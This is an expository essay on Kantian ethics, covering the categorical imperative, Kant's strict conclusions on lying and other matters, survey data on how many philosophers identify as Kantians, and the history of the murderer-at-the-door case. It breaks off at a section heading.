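# Kantian Ethics Today: Who Holds It, and How Far They Accept Kant's Strict Conclusions

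## Kant's moral theory and the sense in which it is strict

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) was a German philosopher. His moral theory rests on the claim that morality is a requirement of reason itself, and so binds every being that can reason, whatever that being wants. Philosophers class the theory under deontology, the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Kant drew strict conclusions from his theory. He held that lying is always wrong, even to a murderer looking for one's friend, and he took severe positions on suicide, sex, punishment and rebellion. Many philosophers who call themselves Kantians reject or reinterpret at least some of these conclusions.

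Kant sets out most of his moral theory in two books. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he searches for the supreme principle of morality, and in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he presents his system of particular duties. Scholars cite both by the volume and page of the standard German edition. The *Groundwork* is in volume 4, so 4:422 means page 422 of that volume, and the later book is in volume 6.

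### Maxims and universal law

Kant judges actions by their maxims. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, and it states what the person does, in what circumstances and for what purpose (Robert Johnson and Adam Cureton, *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised 2025). Two people can do outwardly the same thing on different maxims. In Kant's example, a merchant who charges a child the same price as anyone else may do so because honesty is a duty, or because a reputation for fair prices brings in customers (4:397). Much of the later argument over Kant's strict conclusions depends on how to state the maxim of a given act.

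Kant calls commands of reason imperatives and divides them into two kinds. A hypothetical imperative, such as "do not lie, if you want to keep your good name," applies to a person who has a certain aim. A categorical imperative, such as "do not lie, even if no disgrace would follow," applies without any such condition (4:441). Kant thinks there is fundamentally only one categorical imperative, though he words it in several ways.

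The first wording is the Formula of Universal Law, under which one may act only on a maxim that one could at the same time will to become a universal law (4:421). Kant adds a variant in which the agent imagines the maxim as a law of nature. Johnson and Cureton, following Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, divide the test into steps. The agent states the maxim and imagines a world in which everyone, by natural necessity, acts on it in the same circumstances. The agent then asks whether the maxim is conceivable in that world and, if it is, whether one could rationally will to act on it there. Commentators say that a maxim that is not conceivable involves a contradiction in conception, and that one that fails only at the last step involves a contradiction in the will.

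Kant gives the example of a man who needs a loan (4:422). The man knows that he will never be able to repay it and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to. His maxim is to borrow when he believes he is short of money and to promise repayment, although he knows it will never come. If everyone in need acted this way as a law of nature, nobody would believe such promises, and lenders would laugh at them as "vain pretense". But the man's plan depends on a lender believing him. His maxim therefore fails at the stage of conception, because his false promise could not succeed in a world where everyone in need acted on that maxim.

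The imagined world shows that the man relies on other people to keep a rule from which he excuses himself. Kant thinks wrongdoing is generally like this. We want the opposite of our maxim to remain a law, but we make an exception for ourselves, "even only for this once" (4:424). Kant does consider the worry that liars lose other people's trust (4:402), but he sets it aside as a matter of prudence, since a lie may sometimes benefit the liar. Nor does he predict that one false promise will end the practice of lending.

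Interpreters disagree about what kind of contradiction the borrower falls into. Johnson and Cureton present it as logical, because he must conceive of a world that both contains and lacks the practice of promising. Christine Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, reads it as practical. On her account, a maxim fails when its universal practice would stop the action from achieving its purpose, and false promising would no longer get anyone ready cash if everybody tried it. Kant's own sentence gives some support to both readings, because he writes that the law would make impossible both the promise and the end one might have in making it. Both readings rule out the borrower's false promise, but the choice between them may matter a good deal for lies told in other circumstances, since on Korsgaard's reading one has to ask whether a particular sort of lie would still work if everyone told it.

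Other maxims pass this stage but fail a later one. A prosperous man sees others in hardship and resolves neither to rob them nor to help them (4:423). A world of such people is conceivable, and Kant thinks it might even go better than one in which everyone talks about benevolence but cheats when he can. But the man cannot will a world of such indifference, because he will sometimes need help and would have cut himself off from it. Kant argues similarly against neglecting one's talents, but Johnson and Cureton find this argument hardly convincing. Kant asserts that a rational being necessarily wills the development of all its capacities, which nobody has the time or energy to attempt. Johnson and Cureton propose instead that everyone wills their own happiness, which depends on some people developing some talents, so nobody can consistently will a world in which no one develops any. This argument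 supports a more modest duty than Kant's wording suggests.

### Humanity and the kingdom of ends

Under Kant's second wording, the Formula of Humanity, one must treat humanity, in oneself and in everyone else, always at the same time as an end and never merely as a means (4:429). By "humanity" Kant means the capacity to set ends by reason and pursue them, which any rational being would have, human or not. The word "merely" matters because the formula allows some uses of other people as means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of transport, and Johnson and Cureton point out that this is not wrong so long as the passenger acts in a way the driver could consent to, for instance by paying the agreed fare.

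The borrower does not meet that condition. Kant writes that the lender cannot possibly agree to being treated this way and cannot share the end of the action (4:429–430). Korsgaard stresses the word "cannot". The lender might be fond of the borrower and happy to part with the money, but the promise would still wrong her. A false promise works only on someone who does not know it is false, so if she sees through it and hands over the money anyway, she is making a gift or pretending to be taken in. A lender who is deceived also has no chance to choose the borrower's end, because she thinks he will return the money when he means to keep it. Korsgaard's test of possible assent is one of several rival accounts of what it is to use someone merely as a means.

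In a footnote, Kant warns against confusing his principle with the familiar rule of not doing to others what one would not want done to oneself (4:430n). Under that rule, a man who would gladly go without help could excuse himself from helping others, and a criminal could argue against the judge who punishes him. The rule also contains no duties to oneself.

Kant moves from these formulas to the idea of a kingdom of ends, or "realm of ends" in some translations. This is an ideal community of rational beings under common laws, in which each member both makes and obeys the laws and all treat one another as ends (4:433). Persons in it have a dignity that admits of no equivalent, unlike things with a price, which an equivalent could replace (4:434). Kant tells us to act as lawmaking members of this community even though it does not exist. He knows that we cannot count on others to do the same,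 but he holds that the law "remains in full force" regardless (4:438–439). Korsgaard quotes that line at the start of her paper and sees it as the source of one of the great difficulties with Kant's ethics, that it seems to leave us powerless in the face of evil.

Kant regarded the formulas as versions of a single law and recommended the universal law formula for strict moral judgement (4:436–437). Johnson and Cureton think the most straightforward reading of this is that every formula yields the same duties. But Allen Wood observes, in the notes to his translation of Kant's *Groundwork*, that in the later *Metaphysics of Morals* Kant derives fifteen of the ethical duties he lists from the Formula of Humanity, and that only the remaining one, beneficence, has any connection with the universal law argument. A philosopher who gives up the universal law test as a working procedure can therefore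 keep most of Kant's ethical duties and most of his reasons for them.

### Perfect and imperfect duties

A maxim can fail the universal law test in two ways, each corresponding to a kind of duty. If it cannot be conceived as a universal law, acting on it breaks a strict or narrow duty. If it can be conceived as one but nobody could will it, acting on it conflicts with a wide duty (4:424). The maxim of making a lying promise cannot be conceived as a universal law, so the duty not to make such a promise is perfect. A perfect duty requires doing or omitting a specific act, so a person who has honestly repaid nine loans still may not cheat on the tenth. An imperfect duty requires adopting an end, such as helping others, but leaves open how and how much. Johnson and Cureton, following Thomas Hill, treat the difference as one of form, between "one must never do this" and "one must sometimes and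 to some extent do this".

Kant also distinguishes duties to oneself from duties to others. Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of duty, and Kant gives one example of each in the *Groundwork*.

| | To oneself | To others |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Not to kill oneself to escape suffering | Not to make a lying promise |
| Imperfect | To develop one's talents | To help others pursue their happiness |

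Kant relies heavily on duties to oneself, which may look odd to a modern reader. They follow directly from the Formula of Humanity, which covers one's own person as well as other people's. By 1797 he holds that even lying, as an ethical matter, violates a duty to oneself.

Kant defines a perfect duty as one that permits no exception "to the advantage of inclination" (4:421n), which is narrower than the definition's reputation suggests. It plainly excludes breaking a promise because keeping it has become tiresome. It less clearly excludes an exception made to save another person's life, which need not be a matter of inclination. Kant's argument about the loan is also limited. By itself, it condemns only a maxim of getting money by a false promise. Further steps are needed to conclude that every false promise is wrong, let alone every lie. Wood similarly writes in his notes that universalizing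 can disqualify specific maxims but cannot on its own establish a general duty to keep promises.

Imperfect duties are stricter than their name suggests. In the introduction to the second half of *The Metaphysics of Morals*, published in an older English translation as *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant says that their latitude permits us to limit one maxim of duty by another, but not to make exceptions. For example, love of one's parents may limit the general love of one's neighbour.

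### Right and virtue

*The Metaphysics of Morals* has two parts, published separately. Wood (2012), in *The metaphysics of morals (1797)*, dates the Doctrine of Right probably to January 1797 and the Doctrine of Virtue to August. Kant divides the two parts by what other people can enforce. Others can force a person to act in a certain way, but they cannot force a person to have an end, because people must adopt ends for themselves. Duties of right therefore concern outer freedom, and law can in principle enforce them. Under Kant's principle of right, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law (6:230). Duties of virtue concern ends and character. Kant names two ends that everyone ought to have, their own perfection and the happiness of others. He argues that one's own happiness cannot be a duty because people already want it, and that the perfection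 of others cannot be one because no one can set another person's moral ends for them.

A court can make the borrower repay the loan, but it cannot make him care how the lender's life goes. In 1797 Kant discusses promises under right, the part of morality that can be enforced.

The line between right and virtue is not tidy. In a chart in his *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant pairs duties of right with perfect duties and ethical duties with imperfect ones. Yet the Doctrine of Virtue contains strict duties to oneself, including those against lying and suicide, so a duty can be perfect even if no court can enforce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* lists other contrasts Kant draws between right and virtue, such as outer against inner freedom and acts against motives, and cites O'Neill as doubting whether they are consistent.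 Philosophers also dispute how far right depends on the categorical imperative. Wood and Marcus Willaschek hold that the Doctrine of Right is independent of Kant's wider ethical system, while Paul Guyer and Michael Nance defend its place within that system. Punishment and rebellion are matters of right, so if Wood and Willaschek are correct, a mistake of Kant's about either need not count against his ethics.

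### What "strict" means

Critics who call Kant a rigorist have had different complaints in mind, which Timmermann (2025) separates in a note in the introduction to *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie*. The subject here is absolutism, the view that some kinds of act are always wrong, whatever the consequences. This is what readers object to when they object to the rigorism of Kant's views on lying.

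In German scholarship the word more often refers to a thesis about motives, that a person acts morally only when acting from duty, without inclination or even against it. The usual evidence is Kant's example of a kind man whose grief has deadened his sympathy but who still helps people because he ought to. Kant writes that only then does the man's action have "its authentic moral worth" (4:398). According to Johnson and Cureton, Kant's defenders reply that he is describing which consideration should be decisive and does not object to warm feelings as such. This dispute concerns the worth of an action and leaves open which actions are permissible. Someone could cheerfully keep an exceptionless rule against lying, or insist on the purest motives and still think that some lies are right.

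Timmermann notes that Korsgaard uses "rigorism" in yet another way, for the demandingness of imperfect duties such as the duty of aid. Kant's text only partly supports the charge that these duties are too demanding. He requires people to give up part of their welfare for others without hope of return, and says that no one can fix exactly how much. But he also holds that a maxim of sacrificing one's own true needs to other people's happiness would contradict itself as a universal law. Timmermann also mentions a technical use in Kant's own writing, concerning whether a person's basic disposition can be morally neutral.

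Absolutism is also easily confused with two foundational features of Kant's theory. Kant holds that moral commands are categorical, so they bind people whatever they want, and universal, so they hold for every rational being (4:389). Neither feature implies that a short rule such as "do not lie" has no exceptions. A rule that made an exception for lying to murderers, for example, could bind everyone just as unconditionally. Korsgaard notes that unsympathetic readers suspect Kant of mistaking principles that hold only in general for absolute laws. To answer them, a defender of the strict conclusions has to argue for each rule and cannot rely on the word "categorical" alone.

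### Three separate questions

We can ask whether Kant held a given severe conclusion, whether his principles imply it, and whether it is correct. His writings are the best evidence of what he held. Whether his principles imply the conclusion depends on the formulas and on the right description of the maxim. Kant has no special authority on this second question, since philosophers can misjudge what follows from their own views. Whether the conclusion is correct is a question of moral argument, and Kant's endorsement would not be a reason to accept it.

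The ban on lying shows why we should distinguish whether Kant held a conclusion, whether his principles imply it, and whether it is true. In an essay of 1797, Kant considers a murderer who asks where his intended victim is, and maintains that a person who cannot avoid answering must answer truthfully. Some readers may accept that Kant held this but deny that his principles imply it, as H. J. Paton did when he blamed the essay on bad temper and old age. Others may think his principles do imply this conclusion, and reject the principles because they think it is false. Still others may agree with Augustine, who condemned all lies as sinful some fourteen centuries before Kant, but think Kant's principles fail to prove that lying is always wrong.

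The questions do constrain one another in one way. If Kant's principles are true and imply a conclusion, the conclusion is true, so a Kantian who rejects it must either dispute the implication or change the principles. Readers are also tempted to let their answer to one question influence their answer to another. Timmermann observes that sympathetic readers are reluctant to attribute to Kant a view they consider indefensible. But the fact that a view is indefensible is poor evidence that Kant did not hold it.

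## How many philosophers are Kantians, and what the label commits them to

The best evidence on how many philosophers are Kantians comes from David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey. About one in ten of the philosophers who completed it identified with Kant. Roughly a third favoured deontology, and nearly a fifth of those who answered a question about practical reason chose the Kantian view. These groups partly overlap, and a philosopher could belong to all three without accepting any of Kant's strict conclusions.

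### The 2020 PhilPapers Survey

Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey in October and November 2020. Of these, 6,112 held regular posts in philosophy departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, and the other 1,573 worked elsewhere but had published in English. In all, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Of its 100 questions, everyone received the same 40 and a random ten of the remaining 60, and could then answer as many of the others as they liked.

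In a background question, respondents named the nonliving philosophers X for whom they would describe themselves or their work as "X-ian". Kant came third with 188 respondents, after Aristotle with 238 and Hume with 221. Wittgenstein and David Lewis followed with 117 each. Respondents could name more than one philosopher, so some of the 188 may also have called themselves Humeans. PhilPapers' *Available population samples* also puts Kant third among all 3,226 respondents to the 2009 edition, behind Hume and Aristotle.

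Other questions were about positions, and respondents could accept or lean toward more than one answer. The table gives the answers most relevant to Kant's ethics, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The percentages exclude people who skipped a question or did not know the issue well enough to answer.

| Question | Answer | Favoured it | Favoured it alone | People answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
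| Normative ethics | Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% | 1,741 |
| Practical reason | Kantian | 18.9% | 15.9% | about 890 |
| Nature of morality | Constructivism | 20.8% | 17.7% | 1,024 |
| Footbridge case | Don't push | 56.0% | 55.8% | 1,740 |
| Trolley problem | Don't switch | 13.3% | 12.6% | 1,736 |
| Capital punishment | Permissible | 17.7% | 17.7% | 1,122 |

The alternatives to deontology were consequentialism, on which the rightness of an act depends on its results, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Virtue ethics was the most popular, at 37.0%, while consequentialism was favoured by 30.6%. Many people combined views, and only 343 of the 558 who favoured deontology chose it alone. Among people who chose a single theory, deontology was the least popular of the three. Excluding people who gave none of the listed answers, 48.7% of specialists in normative ethics favoured deontology,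 compared with 37.2% of other philosophers.

Support for deontology shows little sign of a trend. In comparable departments, the share of philosophers choosing deontology alone fell from 25.9% in 2009 to 22.5% in 2020. But the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several theories, and consequentialism fell too, from 23.6% to 21.3%.

A Kantian about practical reason holds, roughly, that reason can determine what we should do and motivate us to do it without a prior desire. On the rival Humean view, reason serves desires we already have. This question is closer to the foundations of Kant's ethics than the question about deontology. Answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.5 among the 709 people whose responses to both Bourget and Chalmers could compare. This is one of the stronger correlations in the survey, but many people still hold one view without the other.

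A cautious estimate, then, is that somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of the respondents were Kantians in some sense.

### What the figures leave open

Deontology includes much more than Kant's ethics. Some deontologists follow W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century who held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, and that any of them can give way to a weightier one. A Rossian thinks there is a reason not to lie even when lying has good results, but that saving a life can easily outweigh that reason. Some Kantians dislike being called deontologists. In "Leaving Deontology Behind", the last chapter of *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), Barbara Herman argued that Kant's ethics rests on a conception of value that its usual classification as deontology hides.

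The figure for constructivism is also an unreliable count of Kantians, since it includes some people who aren't Kantians and misses some who are. Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would settle on by a proper procedure of reasoning, rather than being there to be discovered. John Rawls developed a version that he called Kantian, but others build constructivist theories on Hume. Wood is certainly a Kantian but not a constructivist. In *Kantian Ethics*, a review of Wood's book of the same name, Birondo (2008) quotes Wood's remark that "Kantian constructivism in ethics" is an "oxymoron". Wood reads Kant as a moral realist, who thinks that human beings have their worth regardless of what anyone thinks.

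A philosopher could call herself a Kantian because of Kant's work outside ethics, while being a consequentialist in ethics. Kant's theories of knowledge and of the structure of experience are at least as famous as his moral theory. When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to choose between empiricism and rationalism, 25 respondents wrote in "Kantian". Their only question about what Kant himself believed concerned his metaphysics. They asked whether the things we experience and things as they are in themselves make up one world or two, and 45.4% said one and 34.9% said two.

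The respondents also selected themselves. Bourget and Chalmers compared them with the people they had invited by gender, region and field, and correcting for gender and field hardly changed the figure for deontology, but they could not correct for unobserved traits. Historians of philosophy were underrepresented by about a quarter, and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were overrepresented by half. Since many Kant scholars are historians, the survey may undercount committed Kantians. It also left out philosophers who do not publish in English, which matters more for Kant than for most authors because there is so much German scholarship on him. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept that it is reasonable to complain that their questions were skewed toward certain traditions, and agree that the listed answers often overlapped and did not cover every position.

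None of the survey's 100 questions was about lying, suicide, sexual morality or rebellion. Capital punishment is the only subject it covered on which Kant took a severe position, and 75.1% of those who answered thought it impermissible. That figure does not separate Kantians from everyone else, and even the 17.7% who thought it permissible need not share Kant's view that the state must execute murderers. On a separate question about moral principles, 54.6% favoured generalism, the view that morality rests on general principles, over particularism, the view that it does not. Generalists need not accept Kant's strict conclusions, because a general principle can have exceptions built into it.

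Daily Nous, in *What Predicts Professional Philosophers' Views?*, describes a later study in which David Yaden and Derek Anderson used many of the same questions to look for links between philosophers' views and their psychological traits. They wanted to find associations that others could test, so their work adds little to a count of Kantians.

### The footbridge and the trolley

Two of the questions seem to test strictness. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most respondents (63.4%) thought one ought to switch the trolley, and 13.3% thought one ought not to. But 56.0% were against pushing the man, and 22.0% were for it.

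The 56.0% is not a count of deontologists, let alone Kantians. In PhilPapers' detailed results for the footbridge question, 252 of the 482 people who favoured consequentialism did not favour pushing. Some may have been undecided. Others may have had consequentialist reasons to refuse, such as doubts about what happens when people feel free to kill whenever the benefits seem to outweigh the harms.

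The question also doesn't distinguish absolutists from other people who reject consequentialism. An absolutist about killing would refuse to push the man however many lives were at stake, while a Rossian might refuse to push him to save five people but agree to do it to save five thousand. Because the case fixes the number at five, both give the same answer, and we would have to keep raising the number to tell them apart.

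Refusing to switch the trolley is an even worse measure, because a strict Kantian may be willing to switch it. Pushing the man off the bridge uses him as a means, because his body would stop the trolley. The person on the side track plays no part in saving the five, who would be just as safe if that track were empty. Someone who relies on the Formula of Humanity can therefore switch the trolley and still refuse to push the man. Anyone who refuses to switch needs a further reason, such as a ban on all killing.

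The answers are also less stable than one would expect if people were applying a fixed principle. Among those who chose one of the two listed answers to the trolley problem, 89.2% or 77.5% favoured switching, depending on whether they saw the footbridge case before or after it. This would not surprise Wood, who, according to Birondo, considers such examples "cartoonishly abstract" and thinks it a serious mistake to test Kant's universal law formula against our reactions to them.

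### Whether deontologists behave more honestly

If deontologists took honesty more seriously than other philosophers, their conduct might show it. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) offer some evidence in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*. In early 2009 they sent questionnaires to 980 professors in five American states and received 573 replies, including 198 from ethicists and 208 from other philosophers. Asked which kind of ethical theory appealed to them most, 23% of the philosophers chose deontology, 14% consequentialism and 29% virtue ethics, while 31% had no settled position. As in the PhilPapers Survey, deontology was more popular among ethicists (29%) than among other philosophers (17%).

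To check some of the answers, Schwitzgebel and Rust looked up whether professors who claimed to belong to the American Philosophical Association were on its membership list. They also sent each professor up to three emails that seemed to come from students, and compared the replies with how reliably the professors said they answered such messages. Across all the measures, 56% of the ethicists and 56% of the other philosophers gave at least one suspicious answer.

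Schwitzgebel and Rust's results did not support a suggestion they had often heard from colleagues, that deontologists behave worse than other philosophers. Virtue ethicists took a more neutral view of joining the association and of donating blood and organs, and they were the least likely to report being organ donors. The researchers detected no other differences by theory, including in honesty.

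This is weak evidence that deontologists and others are equally honest. Only about ninety philosophers in the sample chose deontology, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and the questionnaire did not distinguish Kantians from Rossians. Schwitzgebel and Rust also stress that a scrupulously honest person can give a suspicious answer, since people misremember. And overstating how many emails one answers is very different from lying to save a friend, the case where Kant's view is hardest to accept.

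### Kant's ethics and Kantian ethics

Wood opens his book by distinguishing Kant's ethics from Kantian ethics, as Onora O'Neill had done before him. An account of Kant's ethics has to be accurate to his texts. Kantian ethics should keep to the basic spirit of Kant, but it is judged, in the words that Birondo quotes, by "the standards for thinking philosophically about ethical theory". O'Neill uses "Kantian ethics" for a range of modern positions that claim descent from Kant but differ from him in many ways.

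A Kantian therefore does not have to condemn something just because Kant did. A modern philosopher who builds an attractive theory from Kantian ideas has not shown that Kant believed it.

Wood wants both to rescue the historical Kant from his reputation as a "stiff, inhuman, moralistic Prussian ogre" and to develop the best Kantian theory he can. He can therefore respond to a severe conclusion in two ways. He can argue that Kant never drew it, as he does for some of what readers think the ban on lying covers, or he can grant that Kant drew it and argue that it conflicts with Kant's own principles. According to the publisher's description of *Kantian Ethics* (Wood 2008), he is willing to modify Kant's conclusions when they seem inconsistent with Kant's basic principles. It matters which argument Wood is making, because evidence from Kant's texts can refute the first but does little against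 the second.

Wood also disagrees with Rawls's followers about whether a principle's severe conclusions count against it. In Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, we begin with our considered moral judgements and adjust them and our principles until they fit together. So a firm conviction that one may lie to a murderer counts against any principle that forbids the lie. Wood thinks this misunderstands Kant, because intuitions about cases have "no role whatever to play" in Kant's arguments for his formulas. Kant tries to base the formulas on what we are committed to simply by acting for reasons.

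Wood adds that Kantian principles do not necessarily settle hard moral questions in advance, and that applying them takes judgement. If he is right, a Kantian can reject one of Kant's verdicts and keep the principle, because the verdict never followed from the principle alone. But it then becomes harder to say what the principle commits anyone to, and critics have long complained that the Formula of Humanity is too vague to guide action. Wood replies that we struggle to see what human dignity requires mainly because our institutions come nowhere near protecting it. That may be true of torture or poverty, but it helps less with the murderer at the door, where two people who both respect human dignity can disagree about whether lying to him violates it.

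### Four grades of adherence

Philosophers who call themselves Kantians differ in how much of Kant they accept. Their adherence can be divided into four grades: using his ideas, accepting his basic principle, accepting his system of duties, and accepting his particular verdicts.

Using Kant's ideas commits a philosopher to the least. A medical ethicist may appeal to Kant in arguing that doctors must respect a patient's choices, yet have no opinion about the categorical imperative. Rawls went much further when he modelled his procedure for choosing principles of justice partly on Kant, but he did not set out to restore Kant's whole moral theory. Wood says his own version is closer to Kant's ethics than the Rawlsians' versions "are, or were meant to be". The 188 respondents, in identifying themselves or their work with Kant, committed themselves to no more than using his ideas.

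Accepting the basic principle means holding that the categorical imperative, in at least one of its formulas, is the supreme principle of morality. Korsgaard, O'Neill and Thomas Hill defend some form of it but depart from Kant's conclusions. Korsgaard argues that the universal law formula permits lying to the murderer at the door, and in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) she argues, against Kant, that we owe duties directly to animals. O'Neill treats the universal law test as a way of finding principles that everyone could adopt, and she counts many theories as Kantian that Kant would not have recognised. Hill uses the kingdom of ends as a standpoint for choosing moral rules, and he called one of his papers on suicide "A Modified Kantian View".

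Accepting the system of duties also means keeping the structure of *The Metaphysics of Morals*, with its perfect and imperfect duties, its duties to oneself and its division between right and virtue. Herman comes close to this in *The Moral Habitat* (2021), where she treats Kant's duties as a single system that has to be understood as a whole. Wood also comes close, since he takes duties to oneself seriously and works through Kant's topics one by one. But a philosopher can keep the structure and change its content, for example by agreeing that we have perfect duties to ourselves while denying that suicide always violates one.

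Accepting the particular verdicts means agreeing with Kant about what to do in the cases that trouble his readers. Few philosophers accept all of them, so asking about each verdict separately is more useful. Readers can also easily mistake Kant's interpreters for his adherents. Timmermann warns against softening Kant's views, but this is advice about reading Kant. A scholar can insist that Kant meant the ban on lying strictly without endorsing the ban.

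A philosopher can fit a higher grade without fitting the ones below it. For example, a Catholic philosopher today may condemn every lie on Augustine's grounds while rejecting the categorical imperative. Neither the PhilPapers Survey nor Schwitzgebel and Rust counted the philosophers who accept Kant's verdicts, so evidence about them has to come from what individual philosophers have argued in print.

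## What Kant said about lying

Kant's strict view of lying developed over time. In the 1770s he taught his students that some untruths told under threat are not lies. His account of why lying is wrong also changed.

| Text | What makes a lie wrong | Untruths Kant allows |
|---|---|---|
| Lectures on ethics (1770s) | It breaks a tacit agreement to exchange thoughts | Some that people tell under threat |
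| Doctrine of Right (January 1797) | It infringes another person's right | Legally, those that infringe nobody's right |
| Doctrine of Virtue (August 1797) | It violates a duty to oneself | None, except perhaps empty courtesies |
| "On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy" (September 1797) | It wrongs humanity in general | None, in statements one cannot avoid |

In the *Groundwork* (1785), Kant argued in detail only against the lying promise.

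### The lectures of the 1770s

Early modern philosophers commonly distinguished between a lie (*mendacium*), which is wrong, and a falsification (*falsiloquium*), a deliberate untruth that may be innocent. In *Kant's Duties of Truthfulness* (2025), Timmermann finds that Kant endorsed this distinction in his early lectures, which survive in his students' notes, but rejected it in his later publications.

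On Kant's early view, a liar breaks a tacit social contract that allows people to exchange information. An untruth is a lie only if the speaker has expressly declared that he is willing to tell the other person what he thinks. Bacin (2022), in *Lying, Deception, and Dishonesty*, finds this condition unrealistic, but it leaves room for exceptions. Kant imagines a thief who knows that I have money and asks whether I have any on me. If I keep silent, he will conclude that I do, and if I say yes, he will take it. Kant allows me to defend myself by saying no, because the thief is forcing a statement out of me in order to misuse it, and Kant sees no difference between extorting my admission and extorting my money (27:448).

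A murderer who forces a householder to say where his friend is would likewise be extorting a statement in order to misuse it, so by the reasoning of the lectures, the householder could lie. Paton relied on these lectures when he dismissed the 1797 essay as a lapse. Timmermann agrees with Alasdair MacIntyre, a historian of moral philosophy, that the lecture notes are not reliable evidence for Kant's developed views. But the notes do suggest that Kant once saw the appeal of an exception for threats, so he is less likely to have overlooked it later.

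Kant's late view partly continues his early one. As Bacin points out, Kant already told his students in the 1770s that lying violates a duty to oneself more than a duty to others (27:341), but he made that thought central only in 1797.

### Kant's mature definition

In the Doctrine of Virtue, Kant defines a lie as an intentional untruth in the expression of one's thoughts (6:429). In the essay, he defines it as an intentionally untrue declaration to another person (8:426). Both definitions concern truthfulness, which means saying what one believes. Someone who honestly reports a mistaken belief is therefore not lying, while someone who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true.

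Neither definition mentions harm. Jurists of the time counted an untruth as a lie only if it injured someone. In lectures of the early 1790s, Kant kept that condition for legal purposes but taught that ethics forbids every deliberate untruth (27:700). The definitions don't mention an intention to deceive either, so Bacin infers that Kant can count bald-faced lies as lies. For example, a student might deny cheating to a dean who he knows is aware of his guilt, because he also knows that the dean never punishes anyone without a confession. Kant is not entirely consistent here, since he also writes that a lie requires a second person whom one intends to deceive (6:430).

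Early in 1797, Kant still took a permissive view of untruths as a matter of law. The introduction to the Cambridge translation of *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy* quotes a passage from the Doctrine of Right in which he counts telling people things, "true and sincere or untrue and insincere", as part of everyone's innate freedom. His reason is that listeners can decide whether to believe what they are told. Eight months later he denied that anyone has a right to lie, even to a murderer.

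### The murderer case before Kant

Philosophers and theologians had argued about such cases for centuries. In the Book of Joshua, Rahab hides two Israelite spies in Jericho and tells the king's soldiers that the spies have left. MacIntyre (1994), in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*, describes a tradition that allowed some untruths of this kind. It includes Plato, whose Socrates calls some lies useful against enemies, and Clement of Alexandria, an early Christian theologian who allowed untruths that protected the community from persecutors. Members of this tradition disagreed about whether such an untruth was a permissible lie or not a lie at all.

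Timmermann traces the murderer case to Augustine's *De mendacio*. Firmus, a bishop in North Africa, was hiding a man whom the emperor's messengers had come to find. He told them that he could neither lie nor betray the man, and he did not give in under torture. Augustine then makes the case harder by supposing that the pursuers ask whether the man is in a particular place, so that refusing to answer would give him away. Augustine advises saying that one knows where the man is but will never reveal it.

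Most Enlightenment philosophers were more lenient. Christian Wolff, the leading German philosopher of the generation before Kant, thought that we are sometimes obliged to tell an untruth, for instance to misdirect a man with a drawn sword. Ivashchenko (2026), in *Kant and the Lie as a Threat to Human Epistemic and Moral Autonomy*, found this example in later editions of Wolff's ethics but not in the 1720 first edition. Samuel Johnson also thought that one may lie to a murderer about which way a man has gone, because one already has an obligation not to betray the man.

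Johann David Michaelis, a theologian at Göttingen, took the strict side against Wolff. In an inaugural pamphlet of 1750, he argued that if people were permitted to tell untruths, contracts would no longer bind anyone and the human race would be ruined. In a later book he recommended telling the murderer the truth, because he thought the murderer would take it for a lie. He reasoned that any murderer who isn't stupid will go the other way, so a lie puts the victim in as much danger as the truth would. This advice depends on a guess about the murderer's psychology. It also shows how different lying and deceiving can be, since Michaelis would have us deceive the murderer by telling him the truth.

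### Constant's challenge and Kant's stipulations

In 1796 the French politician and author Benjamin Constant argued in his pamphlet *Des réactions politiques* that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. As proof, he cited a "German philosopher" who had called it a crime to lie to murderers who ask whether the friend they are pursuing is hiding in your house. Karl Friedrich Cramer published a German translation in 1797, with a note that Constant had told him the philosopher was Kant. Kant replied in September 1797 and acknowledged that he had said this somewhere.

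Timmermann points out in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (2025) that Kant had not defended the view in print. Ivashchenko thinks Constant had Michaelis in mind, which would fit the published record better but requires us to disbelieve Cramer's report. Whoever Constant meant, Kant accepted the view as his own and defended it.

Constant bases his objection on the claim that one person's duty corresponds to another's right. On his view, we therefore owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant replies that a "right to the truth" makes no sense, because it would let someone decide whether a statement is true or false, as an owner decides what to do with property, and that a person can have a right only to his own truthfulness. Kant also denies that the duty of truthfulness depends on whom one is talking to.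 He agrees that a lie would not wrong the murderer, so Constant does not refute him by pointing out that the murderer has no right to the truth.

Kant adds two stipulations, that the householder cannot avoid answering yes or no and that someone is unjustly forcing him to speak. Timmermann explains that the murderer is threatening to kill the householder as well. This rules out silence and Augustine's way of refusing. Kant does not ask the householder to volunteer anything, though Thomas De Quincey, the English essayist, mocked him for making it every good man's duty to point out the hiding place. The case is popularly called the "murderer at the door", but neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door, and in other versions from the period the pursuer bursts into the room with his sword drawn.

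Kant holds that the householder has neither a right nor a duty to lie in this situation. In *The Intricacies of Constant's Example* (2025), Timmermann notes that Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a younger philosopher who discussed the case in 1798, agreed with Kant and was the more radical moralist.

### The argument from contract

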